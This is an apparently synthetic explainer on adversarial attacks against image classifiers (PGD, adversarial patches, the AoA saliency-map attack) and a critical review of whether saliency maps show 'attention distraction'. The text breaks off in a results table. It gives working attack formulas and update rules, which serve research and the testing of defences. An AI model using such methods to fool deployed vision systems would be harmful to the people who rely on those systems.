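# Attention distraction attacks on image classifiers, and what saliency maps show of them

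## What are adversarial images, and what do saliency maps measure?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "tiger cat" or "airliner". An attention distraction attack alters the picture so that the label is wrong, supposedly by drawing the classifier's "attention" away from the object and towards another part of the image. The evidence that attacks work this way comes mostly from saliency maps, which score each pixel or region by its contribution to the classifier's output for one class. The attacks and the maps both became research topics around 2013, and many of them use the same piece of calculus, which is a large part of why the two topics are now closely linked.

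The classifiers discussed here are neural networks that take in pixel values and output one score per label. The label with the highest score is the prediction. Many of the experiments use ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 labels. A last step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities. Convolutional networks, the older design, slide small filters over the image to produce layers of feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record how strongly each filter responded at each position. Vision transformers cut the image into square patches and repeatedly mix information between them.

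### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is one that someone has deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier mislabels it. The perturbation is the altered image minus the original. The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they used optimisation to search for the smallest perturbation $r$ for which the network assigns $l$ to $x + r$, while keeping every pixel in its valid range from 0 to 1. For AlexNet, an early convolutional network for ImageNet, they printed a set of altered images that look unchanged to a person but were all labelled "ostrich" by the network. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065.

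A perturbation's direction can matter more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, which made them hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations of about 0.06 in the direction the optimiser found reduced accuracy to 0%.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple account of why direction matters so much. Suppose a model multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every value by $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, every change raises the sum, and the total increase is $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. With $\epsilon$ at 8/255 (eight brightness levels) and weights averaging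 0.001 in size, the sum rises by about 4.7, although each value contributes very little. Random noise of the same size raises the sum about as often as it lowers it, so most of its effect cancels. Deep networks are not linear, but the paper argues that they are close enough to linear for the same method to work. A one-step attack based on this idea made a convolutional network misclassify 87.15% of the images in a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

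The definition has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input produced by a small, well-crafted perturbation of a real one. As its title suggests, the problem remains unsolved for convolutional networks.

### Goals, access and budgets

A targeted attack tries to make the classifier predict one particular wrong label, as in the ostrich pictures, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, call the untargeted version weaker because the attacker doesn't choose which wrong label the classifier predicts.

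Attackers also differ in what they know. In the white-box setting, the attacker can read the network's architecture and all its parameters, and so can compute how the output responds to each pixel. In the black-box setting, the attacker can at most submit images and observe the results. Black-box attackers usually use a surrogate model, which they can inspect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) assume white-box access in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, and justify this partly by noting that earlier work had trained surrogates from black-box access alone. The attacker builds adversarial images against the surrogate and hopes that they transfer, meaning that they also fool the model under attack. Szegedy and colleagues had already observed transfer, but it was inconsistent. Digits built against a network with two hidden layers of 200 units fooled one with layers of 100 units 20.3%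 of the time, and the rate in the opposite direction was 6.6%.

An attack's success rate means rather little unless the attacker's access to the network is also stated. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports results for a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial images to make it resistant to them. The network labelled 87.3% of ordinary test images correctly. Its accuracy was 50.0% under a seven-step attack with full access, and 64.2% when the same attack was run on an independently trained copy and the images were transferred. When the copy had been trained only on ordinary images, accuracy was 86.0%, so the attack had almost no effect.

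The budget limits what the attacker may change. Some limit is necessary because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who may shift each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into uniform grey. One kind of budget allows a small change to every pixel, usually with a cap $\epsilon$ on the largest change to any pixel value (the max norm, written $\ell_\infty$). A common cap for photographs is 8/255. Another kind allows large changes to a few pixels and none to the rest. Subramanya and colleagues cite work by Su and colleagues in which changing one pixel was enough to fool a classifier.

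The third kind of budget is the adversarial patch, a small region in which the attacker may paint anything. With a mask $m$ that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and patch contents $z$, the altered image is

$$\tilde{x} = x \odot (1 - m) + z \odot m,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A patch is plainly visible, but an attacker can print it and stick it on something. In the tests that Subramanya and colleagues ran, a 64 × 64 patch in the corner of a 224 × 224 image, about 8.2% of its area, moved the prediction of a convolutional network called VGG19 to a randomly chosen target label on 99.98% of 50,000 ImageNet images.

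### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to find a perturbation inside a budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when a network with parameters $\theta$ does badly at giving image $x$ its correct label $y$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the loss small. PGD holds $\theta$ fixed and adjusts the image to make the loss large. Mądry and colleagues write the update as

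$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

The starting point $x^0$ is the original image plus a random perturbation within the budget. The attacker then computes the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each pixel value rose. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass. The function $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ then returns any value that has left the allowed set $S$ around the original to the nearest allowed value. The attacker repeats the process from the gradient computation, using the new image.

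On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with a budget of 8 brightness levels, a step of 2 and 7 steps. A pixel value of 100 may then range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and the gradient stays positive, it goes to 107 and then to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108, where it stays. Seven steps of 2 could move a value 14 levels, so the projection is needed to keep it within the budget of 8.

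For a targeted attack, Zhang and colleagues replace $y$ with the target label and change the plus sign to a minus, so that the update lowers the loss for the target label. Taking a single step of size $\epsilon$ from the original image gives the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues.

PGD became the default attack because of an experiment on its reliability. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture is based on small images from two datasets, and it concerns the loss, not where in the picture the changes fall. An attacker who cares about their location can keep the PGD loop and add a term to the loss, as Subramanya and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues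 both do to influence saliency maps.

### Four kinds of saliency map

The plainest saliency map is the input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the observation that in a linear model the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates the score $S_c$ for class $c$:

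$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

The map assigns each pixel the largest absolute value of $w$ across its colour channels, which takes one backward pass to compute. PGD uses nearly the same calculation, but with the loss in place of a class score. Simonyan and colleagues interpret large values as marking the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most, which are also the pixels an attacker would want to find. The map carries some information about where objects are. Combined with a segmentation step, it located objects with 46.4% error in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, against 29.9% for the winner, which, unlike this method, was trained on location labels. But the map gives only the slope at one point, and taking absolute values discards whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the class score.

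Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works on the feature maps of a convolutional layer, normally the last one, where the filters respond to things like parts of objects while the grid still preserves rough position. Write $A^k$ for the $k$-th feature map, $A^k_{ij}$ for its value at position $(i,j)$, $y^c$ for the score of class $c$ before the softmax, and $Z$ for the number of positions. The weight of feature map $k$ for class $c$ is the average gradient over the grid:

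$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

The saliency map is then the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero (the function ReLU does this):

$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right).$$

So a region is bright in the map if filters responded there and if stronger responses from those filters would, on average, raise the score for $c$. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because regions with negative values probably belong to other classes. Without this step, the maps highlighted more than the class in question. For VGG, the map is a coarse 14 × 14 grid stretched over the image. Each cell covers about 16 × 16 pixels at the usual input size, so the map cannot show fine structure in a perturbation.

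Relevance propagation takes the score itself and shares it out backwards. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, begin by giving the output neuron a relevance equal to the prediction $f(x)$, and require the total to stay the same in every layer down to the pixels:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(l+1)} = \sum_d R_d^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(1)}.$$

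Each neuron $k$ hands its relevance to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one fed in. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and its connection to $k$ has weight $w_{ik}$, its share is

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}.$$

Suppose neuron $k$ has relevance 6 and received inputs of 4, 1 and −2, which sum to 3. The shares are then 8, 2 and −4, which again sum to 6. The negative share goes to the neuron whose input opposed the others, so the map, unlike Grad-CAM's, can show evidence against a class as well as for it. The formula has to be modified when the inputs sum to zero. More importantly, Bach and colleagues state explicitly that different sharing rules can satisfy conservation and give different maps.

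Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the network. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) covered parts of the image with a grey square and monitored the classifier's output to find out whether the model was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. This is close to the question that distraction attacks raise. In the procedure described by *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), the square moves in fixed steps from left to right and top to bottom, and the changes in activation at each position form the heat map. Occlusion measures the effect of removing part of the picture, whereas a gradient only predicts the effect of a tiny change. It is slow, since moving an 11 × 11 square one pixel at a time over a 224 × 224 image takes 45,796 runs of the network. A photograph with a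 grey square on it is also an odd input, so the square itself may cause some of the drop in score.

These methods do not agree closely with one another. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion, their reference method, over 2,510 images and found a rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This was higher than the correlations for the existing methods they tried, and they took it as a sign of faithfulness. But with a correlation this low, two maps of the same prediction can still highlight very different places.

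### One map per class

Every formula above depends on a class. The input gradient differentiates the class score $S_c$, and Grad-CAM computes its weights $\alpha_k^c$ for class $c$. Occlusion measures the drop in the score of whichever class the experimenter chose. *What is relevant in a text document?* states that relevance propagation redistributes the score of each possible class separately. A 1,000-class network therefore has 1,000 Grad-CAM maps for a single photograph, and a description of a saliency map needs to name the class as well as the image.

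Saliency maps are usually drawn for the label the model predicts. For ordinary images that the model classifies correctly, this is also the correct label, so the choice of label rarely causes trouble. For an adversarial image the two labels differ. The true-class map is drawn for the correct label, and the predicted-class map for the label the model now gives. Selvaraju and colleagues perturbed a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the breed of the dog, about $10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM maps for the dog and the cat still highlighted the two animals. Selvaraju and colleagues did not show the map for "airliner". They concluded that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise, but the result could equally mean that the true-class map does not reflect a total change of prediction.

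A report that a saliency map "moved" has to name the class the map was computed for. Comparing the dog map of the original photograph with the airliner map of the altered one changes both the image and the class, and the dog and airliner maps might well have differed on the original photograph too.

### Three things called attention

Human attention to a picture is largely a matter of where the eyes go and for how long. A convolutional network has no gaze and processes every pixel, so a saliency map does not record where the network "looked", even though people use the vocabulary of attention to describe these maps. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps from a network that answers questions about images with maps of where people looked to answer the same questions. Over 1,374 question-image pairs, the correlation was 0.136, only slightly above chance. A map that differs from where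 a person would look is therefore poor evidence of an attack on its own.

"Attention" in a second sense means a saliency map, which is calculated after the classifier has made its prediction. In this sense, the claim of attention distraction is that the perturbation shifts the map away from the region that shows the object. This can mean only that the shift accompanies the wrong label or, more strongly, that the shift explains it. Comparing heat maps from before and after the perturbation is not enough to establish the stronger claim.

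Attention weights, unlike saliency maps, are part of the computation that produces the label. In a transformer, they set how much each image patch draws on every other patch. Attention distraction in this sense means that the attack changes the weights so that image patches draw less on the object and more on the background or an adversarial patch. An experimenter with access to the network can read the weights directly. The network computes one set of weights per image, so they are not specific to any class. A large weight does not necessarily mean a large influence on the label, because the network does much more processing before it produces the label.

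A saliency map only estimates what the model used, and its accuracy is disputed. Zhang and colleagues hold that such maps explain a classifier's behaviour only partially. When a perturbation is spread over the whole image, there is no known correct map to compare against, because nobody knows beforehand which pixels should be highlighted. A patch comes closer to providing that reference. Subramanya and colleagues reason that if the attacker altered only the pixels inside the patch, the cause of the wrong label must lie there, and an accurate map for the predicted class should highlight it.

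## Do adversarial images really move a classifier's attention?

One version of the idea that adversarial images work by distraction came from studying how changing one pixel of a small photograph could change a network's label. In *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su (2019) compared the feature maps of the original and altered images, layer by layer, in a ResNet (a deep convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10. In a successful attack, the difference began as a point and spread, and by the last layer it strongly affected more than a quarter of the feature map.

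Vargas and Su then proposed the "conflicting saliency" hypothesis, which holds that the altered pixel disturbs the saliency map enough to change the class. On this view, the attack diverts the network's attention. They had not computed any saliency maps to check this, and they left it as an open question.

Vargas and Su's own data gave the hypothesis little support. Of 1,000 attempts, 318 changed the label, but the average disturbance inside the network looked very similar in successful and failed attempts. In one failed attempt, the disturbance was still strong at the last layer, yet the network's confidence in the correct label only fell from 100% to 99%. The pixel's position did matter. When they repeated successful attacks with the same change at a random pixel, 3.1% still worked, compared with 31.3% at an adjacent pixel. *Visualizing One Pixel Attack Using Adversarial Maps* (2020) adds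 that attacks succeed more often in areas of high saliency. This helps an attacker choose a pixel, but it doesn't show that the saliency map moves after the attack.

### Five examples per figure

Kotyan and Vargas (2021) tested this directly in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*. They attacked a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD and with a pixel attack, which changes a few pixels a lot. For each original and adversarial image, they drew saliency maps for the predicted label, the correct label and the wrong label that the attack produced. They used both a variant of the input gradient and Grad-CAM on the last convolutional layer.

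Under the pixel attack, the predicted-class Grad-CAM map moved towards the changed pixels in some cases and away from them in others, while the true-class map changed very little. PGD, by contrast, left the predicted-class map in the same region but badly distorted the true-class map. The gradient maps for PGD differed somewhat from the Grad-CAM maps, with saliency becoming diffuse around the object for both the correct and the wrong class.

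The PGD result fits poorly with the paper's title. If the map for the wrong label still covers the object, the network has not obviously turned to another part of the image. Kotyan and Vargas themselves write that PGD keeps the region of interest intact and manipulates the activations inside the network. "Losing attention" here can only mean that the map for the correct label breaks up, not that something elsewhere in the image distracts the network.

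There is also very little evidence to interpret. Each of Kotyan and Vargas's figures shows three examples of the pixel attack and two of PGD. They measure no distances between maps, do not count how many images behave like the examples, and include no failed attacks for comparison. For the pixel attack, they count movement both towards and away from the changed pixels as support, so it is hard to see which result would have counted against the hypothesis. They nevertheless conclude that the distortion "proves" that perturbations divert attention, which five examples can only suggest.

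### How a map can jump when almost nothing has moved

Kotyan and Vargas did at least draw a separate map for each class. Someone who compares only the maps for the predicted class can see a large shift in attention when there has been hardly any. A network small enough to work out by hand shows how this happens.

Suppose the last layer has two feature maps, each a 2 × 2 grid. Map 1 has the value 4 at top left, where the dog is. Map 2 has 1.8 at bottom right, where there is a ball. Every other value is 0. The network averages each map over its four cells and multiplies the averages by class weights, which are (1, 0.2) for "dog" and (0.1, 2) for "ball":

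$$y^{\text{dog}} = \frac{1 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 1.8}{4} = 1.09, \qquad y^{\text{ball}} = \frac{0.1 \times 4 + 2 \times 1.8}{4} = 1.00.$$

The label is "dog". An attacker then perturbs the image so that the 1.8 becomes 2.2 and nothing else changes. The scores become 1.11 for "dog" and 1.20 for "ball", so the label changes to "ball".

In this network, Grad-CAM's weight for each feature map is a quarter of the class weight. Before the attack, the dog map therefore has 1.00 at top left and 0.09 at bottom right, so 92% of its total is at top left. The other maps are calculated the same way.

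| | Dog score | Ball score | Dog map: share at top left | Ball map: share at bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 1.09 | 1.00 | 91.7% | 90.0% |
| After the attack | 1.11 | 1.20 | 90.1% | 91.7% |

The attack moves the dog map by only 1.6 percentage points and the ball map by 1.7, and the dog score goes up slightly. But a researcher who draws the predicted-class map each time compares the dog map from the first row with the ball map from the second. The bright spot then jumps from 92% top left to 92% bottom right, and it looks as if the ball has distracted the network from the dog. Nearly all of that jump comes from switching to the map of another class.

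If map 2's response is also at top left, on top of the dog, both scores stay exactly the same, because averaging discards position. The same attack still flips the label, but every map is 100% top left both before and after it. The same change in the scores can therefore come with a complete shift in the predicted-class map or no shift at all, depending only on where the evidence for the second class is in the picture.

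Like the toy model, ResNets and Inception v3, an ImageNet network used in several of these studies, average their last feature maps over all positions before a linear output layer. The position of a response in those maps therefore doesn't affect the label, although position can matter in earlier layers. A Grad-CAM map of the last layer can show where the evidence for a class lies, but moving that evidence within the layer can't change the label.

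Comparing maps of the same class does reveal a shift when there is one. If the attacker had raised map 2 from 0 to 2.2, the share of the ball map at bottom right would have gone from 0% to 92%, while the dog map lost only 10 points. This is close to what Kotyan and Vargas describe for the pixel attack, where most of the change is in the map for the wrong class. In that case, the attack has created evidence for the wrong label and left the evidence for the correct one mostly unchanged.

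*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018) contains a case where the choice of class probably matters. The paper introduces an attack that bends an image slightly instead of recolouring its pixels. When the attack was applied to one photograph with several different target labels, the saliency maps for Inception v3 highlighted completely different regions, which the paper takes as a sign that the attack misleads the network's attention. For another photograph with the target "missile", the map stayed on a tower, presumably the most missile-like thing in the picture, under every attack tried. Both results would be expected if the map simply highlights whatever best supports the target label.

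A classifier chooses a label by comparing scores, but a saliency map of one score doesn't show that comparison. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) makes this criticism of Grad-CAM and its relatives, and says they can miss the regions an attacker has manipulated. In the toy network, subtracting the ball's map from the dog's shows the comparison. Before the attack, the top left contributes 0.90 in favour of "dog" and the bottom right contributes 0.81 against it. After the attack, the top left still contributes 0.90, but the bottom right now outweighs it with 0.99.

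### What the measurements found

Wu, Sang and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Activation Rectification and Preservation* (2022, first posted in 2018). They attacked each of the 38,245 ImageNet validation images that Inception v3 labelled correctly, using a single gradient step towards the label in which the network had the lowest confidence. The attack changed the label of 74.1% of the images. For every image, they took the brightest cells of the 8 × 8 Grad-CAM grid before and after the attack, and divided the number of cells in both sets by the number in either. A result of 1 means the sets are identical, and 0 means they share no cells.

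| Brightest cells compared | Overlap, successful attacks | Overlap, failed attacks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.393 | 0.574 | 0.181 |
| 10 | 0.490 | 0.677 | 0.187 |
| 20 | 0.609 | 0.766 | 0.157 |
| 30 | 0.676 | 0.807 | 0.131 |

An overlap of 0.393 means that a little under three of the five brightest cells stayed in place, and 0.574 means that between three and four did. Two random sets of five cells would share fewer than one on average. So the maps change more when the attack succeeds, but even then they usually keep much of their original position. Wu and colleagues repeated the analysis with LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's outputs on partly masked copies of an image. The overlaps were lower overall, but they were still smaller for successful attacks than for failed ones (0.138 versus 0.212 when they kept eight features).

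This is good evidence that successful attacks are associated with larger changes in the maps, but it is harder to say why. Wu and colleagues use the correct label for the maps in their opening illustration, but their definition of the measured map doesn't name a class. If they used the predicted label, they compared maps of two different classes for every successful attack and maps of the same class for every failed one, so some of the gap would appear even if no class's own map had moved more. If they used the correct label throughout, this problem goes away, but a common cause could still explain the association, because the same perturbation may disrupt the features of some images more than others and so change both the map and the label. Their further claim that successful attacks "scatter" attention comes from looking at examples, not from the overlap figures, which measure displacement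 and can't show whether a map has spread out.

Wu and colleagues also compared the map of each image before any attack with the box that human annotators had drawn around the object. The average overlap was 0.647 for images on which the attack later succeeded and 0.701 for those that resisted it. Among 5,857 images with an overlap below 0.5, the attack succeeded on 82.8%. Images that the network recognises partly from the background therefore seem somewhat easier to attack, but that could well be true even if the attack doesn't move attention.

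If moving the map caused errors, larger movements should go with larger losses of accuracy. In *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM*, Chakraborty, Trehan and colleagues (2022) collected the data needed to check this across five networks, each trained to recognise 50 people from face photographs. They built perturbations on ResNet50 with the fast gradient sign method and applied them to all five networks. They measured the change in the Grad-CAM map as $(1 - \text{SSIM})/2$, where SSIM is a standard index of structural similarity between two images, so 0 means the maps are the same. The accuracies below are for images without preprocessing.

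| Network | Accuracy, no attack | Map change, $\epsilon = 0.01$ | Accuracy, $\epsilon = 0.01$ | Map change, $\epsilon = 0.10$ | Accuracy, $\epsilon = 0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 91.9% | 0.099 | 91.6% | 0.127 | 89.9% |
| ResNet50 | 90.5% | 0.128 | 91.9% | 0.292 | 70.6% |
| ResNet101 | 90.9% | 0.085 | 92.2% | 0.262 | 61.8% |
| Inception v3 | 88.5% | 0.161 | 88.5% | 0.296 | 25.3% |
| Xception | 92.6% | 0.162 | 92.6% | 0.280 | 56.4% |

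Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that networks fail because of the shift in attention, but their results fit that conclusion poorly. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, the maps of Inception v3 and Xception had already changed by more than half their eventual maximum, yet neither network had lost any accuracy. At $\epsilon = 0.10$, the maps of ResNet50 and Inception v3 had changed by almost the same amount, but one network was right 70.6% of the time and the other 25.3%. Between $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.10$, Inception v3 lost 32 points of accuracy while its map change rose only from 0.276 to 0.296. Chakraborty and colleagues note that deeper networks perform better than wider ones for a similar shift, which implies that something other than the shift determines accuracy. These are averages, though, and within each network the misclassified faces may still be the ones whose maps moved most.

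*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) reports the reverse case, a wrong label with a nearly unchanged map. It compares Grad-CAM maps before and after four attacks on two ResNets and a transformer, using SSIM and the squared difference between maps. One attack, DeepFool, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It succeeded on every image for every network and dataset, and many of the maps stayed very similar to the originals, although a good number changed noticeably. One explanation that fits both studies is that the map responds to the size of the perturbation, whereas the label depends on whether the perturbation is large enough in the right direction.

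Lorenz and colleagues' definition of an adversarial example requires its attention map to differ from the original image's. If any difference counts, this requirement is nearly always met, because almost any change to the input alters the map a little. The definition also assumes that adversarial images cause distraction, but whether and how far the map moves should be measured.

Much of the evidence from 2025 again consists of selected pictures, and they conflict. *What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025) shows two CIFAR-10 images on which an attack weakens the Grad-CAM map for the word "Airplane", as the distraction hypothesis predicts for the true class. In *TESSER* (2025), an attack built on vision transformers fools other networks, yet the map for the wrong label still overlaps the object, for instance a bird. *ANROT-HELANet* (2025) presents examples for a network designed to resist perturbations.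 Accuracy falls as $\epsilon$ rises from 0.05 to 0.15, while the bright region stays on the object. The map begins to drift only at 0.20, and only for some images, so in this case errors increased well before any visible distraction.

### Separating cause from symptom

A fair comparison needs maps for the same class, ideally for both the correct and the wrong label. It must also measure the distance between the maps and compare it with the distance for failed attacks or for random noise of equal size. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) used a similar control. Predicted and measured changes in attention correlated at 0.41 for attacks on the regions with the most attention, and at about zero for attacks on random regions. This rules out that any local perturbation would give the same pattern, but it doesn't establish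 that the change in attention caused the wrong output. Testing that would require intervening on the attention itself.

Wu and colleagues tried two interventions that come close to isolating the map's effect. First, they added a term to the attack that pushes the map away from its original position, which lowered Inception v3's accuracy under a three-step PGD attack from 13.6% to 10.8%. Second, as a defence, they trained the network to keep the maps of the original and adversarial image alike and to base its prediction on the whole highlighted area. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 100-step PGD attack to 48.5%, from 44.7% with ordinary training on adversarial images. Both effects are modest but in the direction that the distraction hypothesis predicts. Neither intervention changes only the map, because the extra term alters the whole perturbation and the extra training alters the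 whole network.

An attack can also try to change only the saliency map. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) does this with X-Shift, an attack on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. With $\epsilon$ at 4/255 and 400 optimisation steps, X-Shift redirected the heat map while the top prediction stayed the same, so moving the map is not enough to cause an error. A defender of the distraction hypothesis could argue that X-Shift changes the map without changing how the model actually uses the image. That may be right, but it would make a moved map weak evidence of distraction in ordinary attacks too. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) rightly uses Grad-CAM only as a qualitative guide that does not establish causal contribution.

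Intervening on the network's internal values is more informative. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes activation patching as the basic tool for testing such causal claims. The experimenter runs a network on a clean and a corrupted input, copies part of the internal state from the clean run into the corrupted one, and measures whether the original behaviour returns. In the toy network, copying the clean map 2 into the adversarial run restores the scores of 1.09 and 1.00 and the label "dog". Copying map 1 has no effect because the attack did not change it.

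The same procedure could test attention distraction in a real classifier. The experimenter would restore the clean values only in the object's region, then only in the region the map has moved to, and then only in an unrelated region of the same size as a control. If restoring the object's region brings back the correct label, the attack mainly damaged the evidence for the object. If restoring the region the map moved to brings it back, the attack mainly added evidence for something else, which is closer to what people mean by distraction. Kotyan and Vargas, Wu and colleagues, Chakraborty and colleagues, and Lorenz and colleagues compared maps but did not run this kind of test.

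The result might not be clear-cut. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a clean value may not fit its new context and that a network may have several redundant routes to the same output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found only partial recovery when patching vision transformers that count objects. For an image with three objects, copying one rectangle's internal representation from the clean run raised the count from 1 to 2 in the middle layers, but never to 3. An experiment on adversarial images would therefore need to report how much of the gap between the two class scores each region restores, since the label alone would hide a partial effect.

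## How can an attack aim at the saliency map itself, and does it then fool other classifiers?

An attacker with white-box access can target the saliency map directly by including it in the loss, because the map is computed from the pixels. This adds little to an attack on the network itself, because plain PGD already succeeds on nearly every image, and the map term that Wu, Sang and colleagues added to it lowered accuracy only slightly further. Researchers have attacked maps mainly to improve transfer. If different networks rely on the same parts of a picture, an attack that disrupts the surrogate's map may also fool networks that the attacker cannot inspect.

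### Four losses on one map

The best-known attack of this kind is Attack on Attention (AoA), by Chen, He and colleagues, in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet* (2020). They write $h(x, y)$ for the saliency map of image $x$ and class $y$, and compute it with SGLRP, a variant of relevance propagation that separates one class from the others well. Other kinds of saliency map would also work, provided the attacker can calculate how changing each pixel changes the map.

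Let $y_{\text{ori}}$ be the correct label, $y_{\text{sec}}$ the label with the second-highest probability, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ the sum of a map's absolute values, or its total for short. Chen and colleagues tried four losses, each of which the attacker tries to make small:

$$L_{\text{supp}}(x) = \|h(x, y_{\text{ori}})\|_1$$

$$L_{\text{dstc}}(x) = -\left\|\frac{h(x, y_{\text{ori}})}{\max h(x, y_{\text{ori}})} - \frac{h(x_{\text{ori}}, y_{\text{ori}})}{\max h(x_{\text{ori}}, y_{\text{ori}})}\right\|_1$$

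$$L_{\text{bdry}}(x) = \|h(x, y_{\text{ori}})\|_1 - \|h(x, y_{\text{sec}})\|_1$$

$$L_{\log}(x) = \log\frac{\|h(x, y_{\text{ori}})\|_1}{\|h(x, y_{\text{sec}})\|_1}$$

The suppress loss shrinks the total of the true-class map. The boundary loss and its logarithmic version compare the true class with its closest rival. The distract loss compares the current true-class map with the one for the original image, $x_{\text{ori}}$, after dividing each by its own maximum to remove differences in overall brightness. It is the only one of the four losses that depends on where in the picture the heat lies, so it is the only one that directly targets attention distraction. Attacks that paint real objects also use an attention loss.

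Suppose the true-class map has a total of 10 and the rival's map a total of 4. The boundary loss is 6 and the log-boundary loss is $\log(10/4) = 0.92$. An attack then changes the totals to 6 and 7.5. The boundary loss falls to −1.5 and the log-boundary loss to −0.22, both negative because the rival's map now has the larger total. But if every value in the true-class map shrank by the same 40%, the distract loss is still exactly zero, because the map's pattern is the same. An attack can therefore make the log-boundary loss negative without moving any of the map's heat to a different part of the image.

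The logarithm makes the loss independent of the maps' overall scale. Totals of 10 and 4 give a boundary loss of 6, and totals of 100 and 40 give 60, but both pairs give a log-boundary loss of 0.92. Chen and colleagues wanted this because map values differ a great deal between networks. The logarithm also gives more weight to changes in the map with the smaller total. When the correct class has a total of 10 and the rival has 4, the slopes of the log-boundary loss are 1/10 and 1/4 in size, so a unit of heat added to the rival's map counts two and a half times as much as a unit taken from the correct class's map, whereas the boundary loss counts them equally.

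The full AoA loss combines the log-boundary loss with the ordinary one:

$$L_{\text{AoA}}(x) = L_{\log}(x) - \lambda L_{\text{ce}}(x, y_{\text{ori}}).$$

Here $L_{\text{ce}}$ is the cross-entropy, the classification loss that PGD increases. Chen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1,000, which they say gives the two terms similar variance across images.

The rest is close to PGD. The attacker starts from the unaltered image, runs the network forward, propagates relevance back to get the two maps, and computes the gradient $g$ of the AoA loss with respect to the pixels. The update is

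$$x^{k+1} = \text{clip}_\epsilon\left(x^k - \alpha \, \frac{g}{\|g\|_1 / N}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of pixel values. PGD moves every value by the same step, whereas this rule moves each value in proportion to its gradient. With $\alpha = 2$, a value whose gradient is three times the average moves 6 brightness levels, and one with a tenth of the average moves 0.2. The clipping keeps every value within 25.5 levels of the original on the 0 to 255 scale, which is about three times the common limit of 8. The loop stops once the root mean squared error (RMSE), a measure of the typical change per pixel value, exceeds 7. This takes about ten steps.

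### Moved heat or a weaker class?

Chen and colleagues tested the losses on about 1,000 ImageNet images, in five runs of 200, and left out images that the network under test already got wrong. They built the adversarial images on ResNet50 and tested them on seven other networks. With every loss, the images fooled ResNet50 almost every time, so the comparison here is how often they also fool the other networks. The last column below averages the results over all seven.

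| Loss | DenseNet121 | ResNet152 | Inception v3 | NASNetLarge | Mean of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (cross-entropy) | 67.8% | 46.8% | 38.7% | 28.4% | 44.1% |
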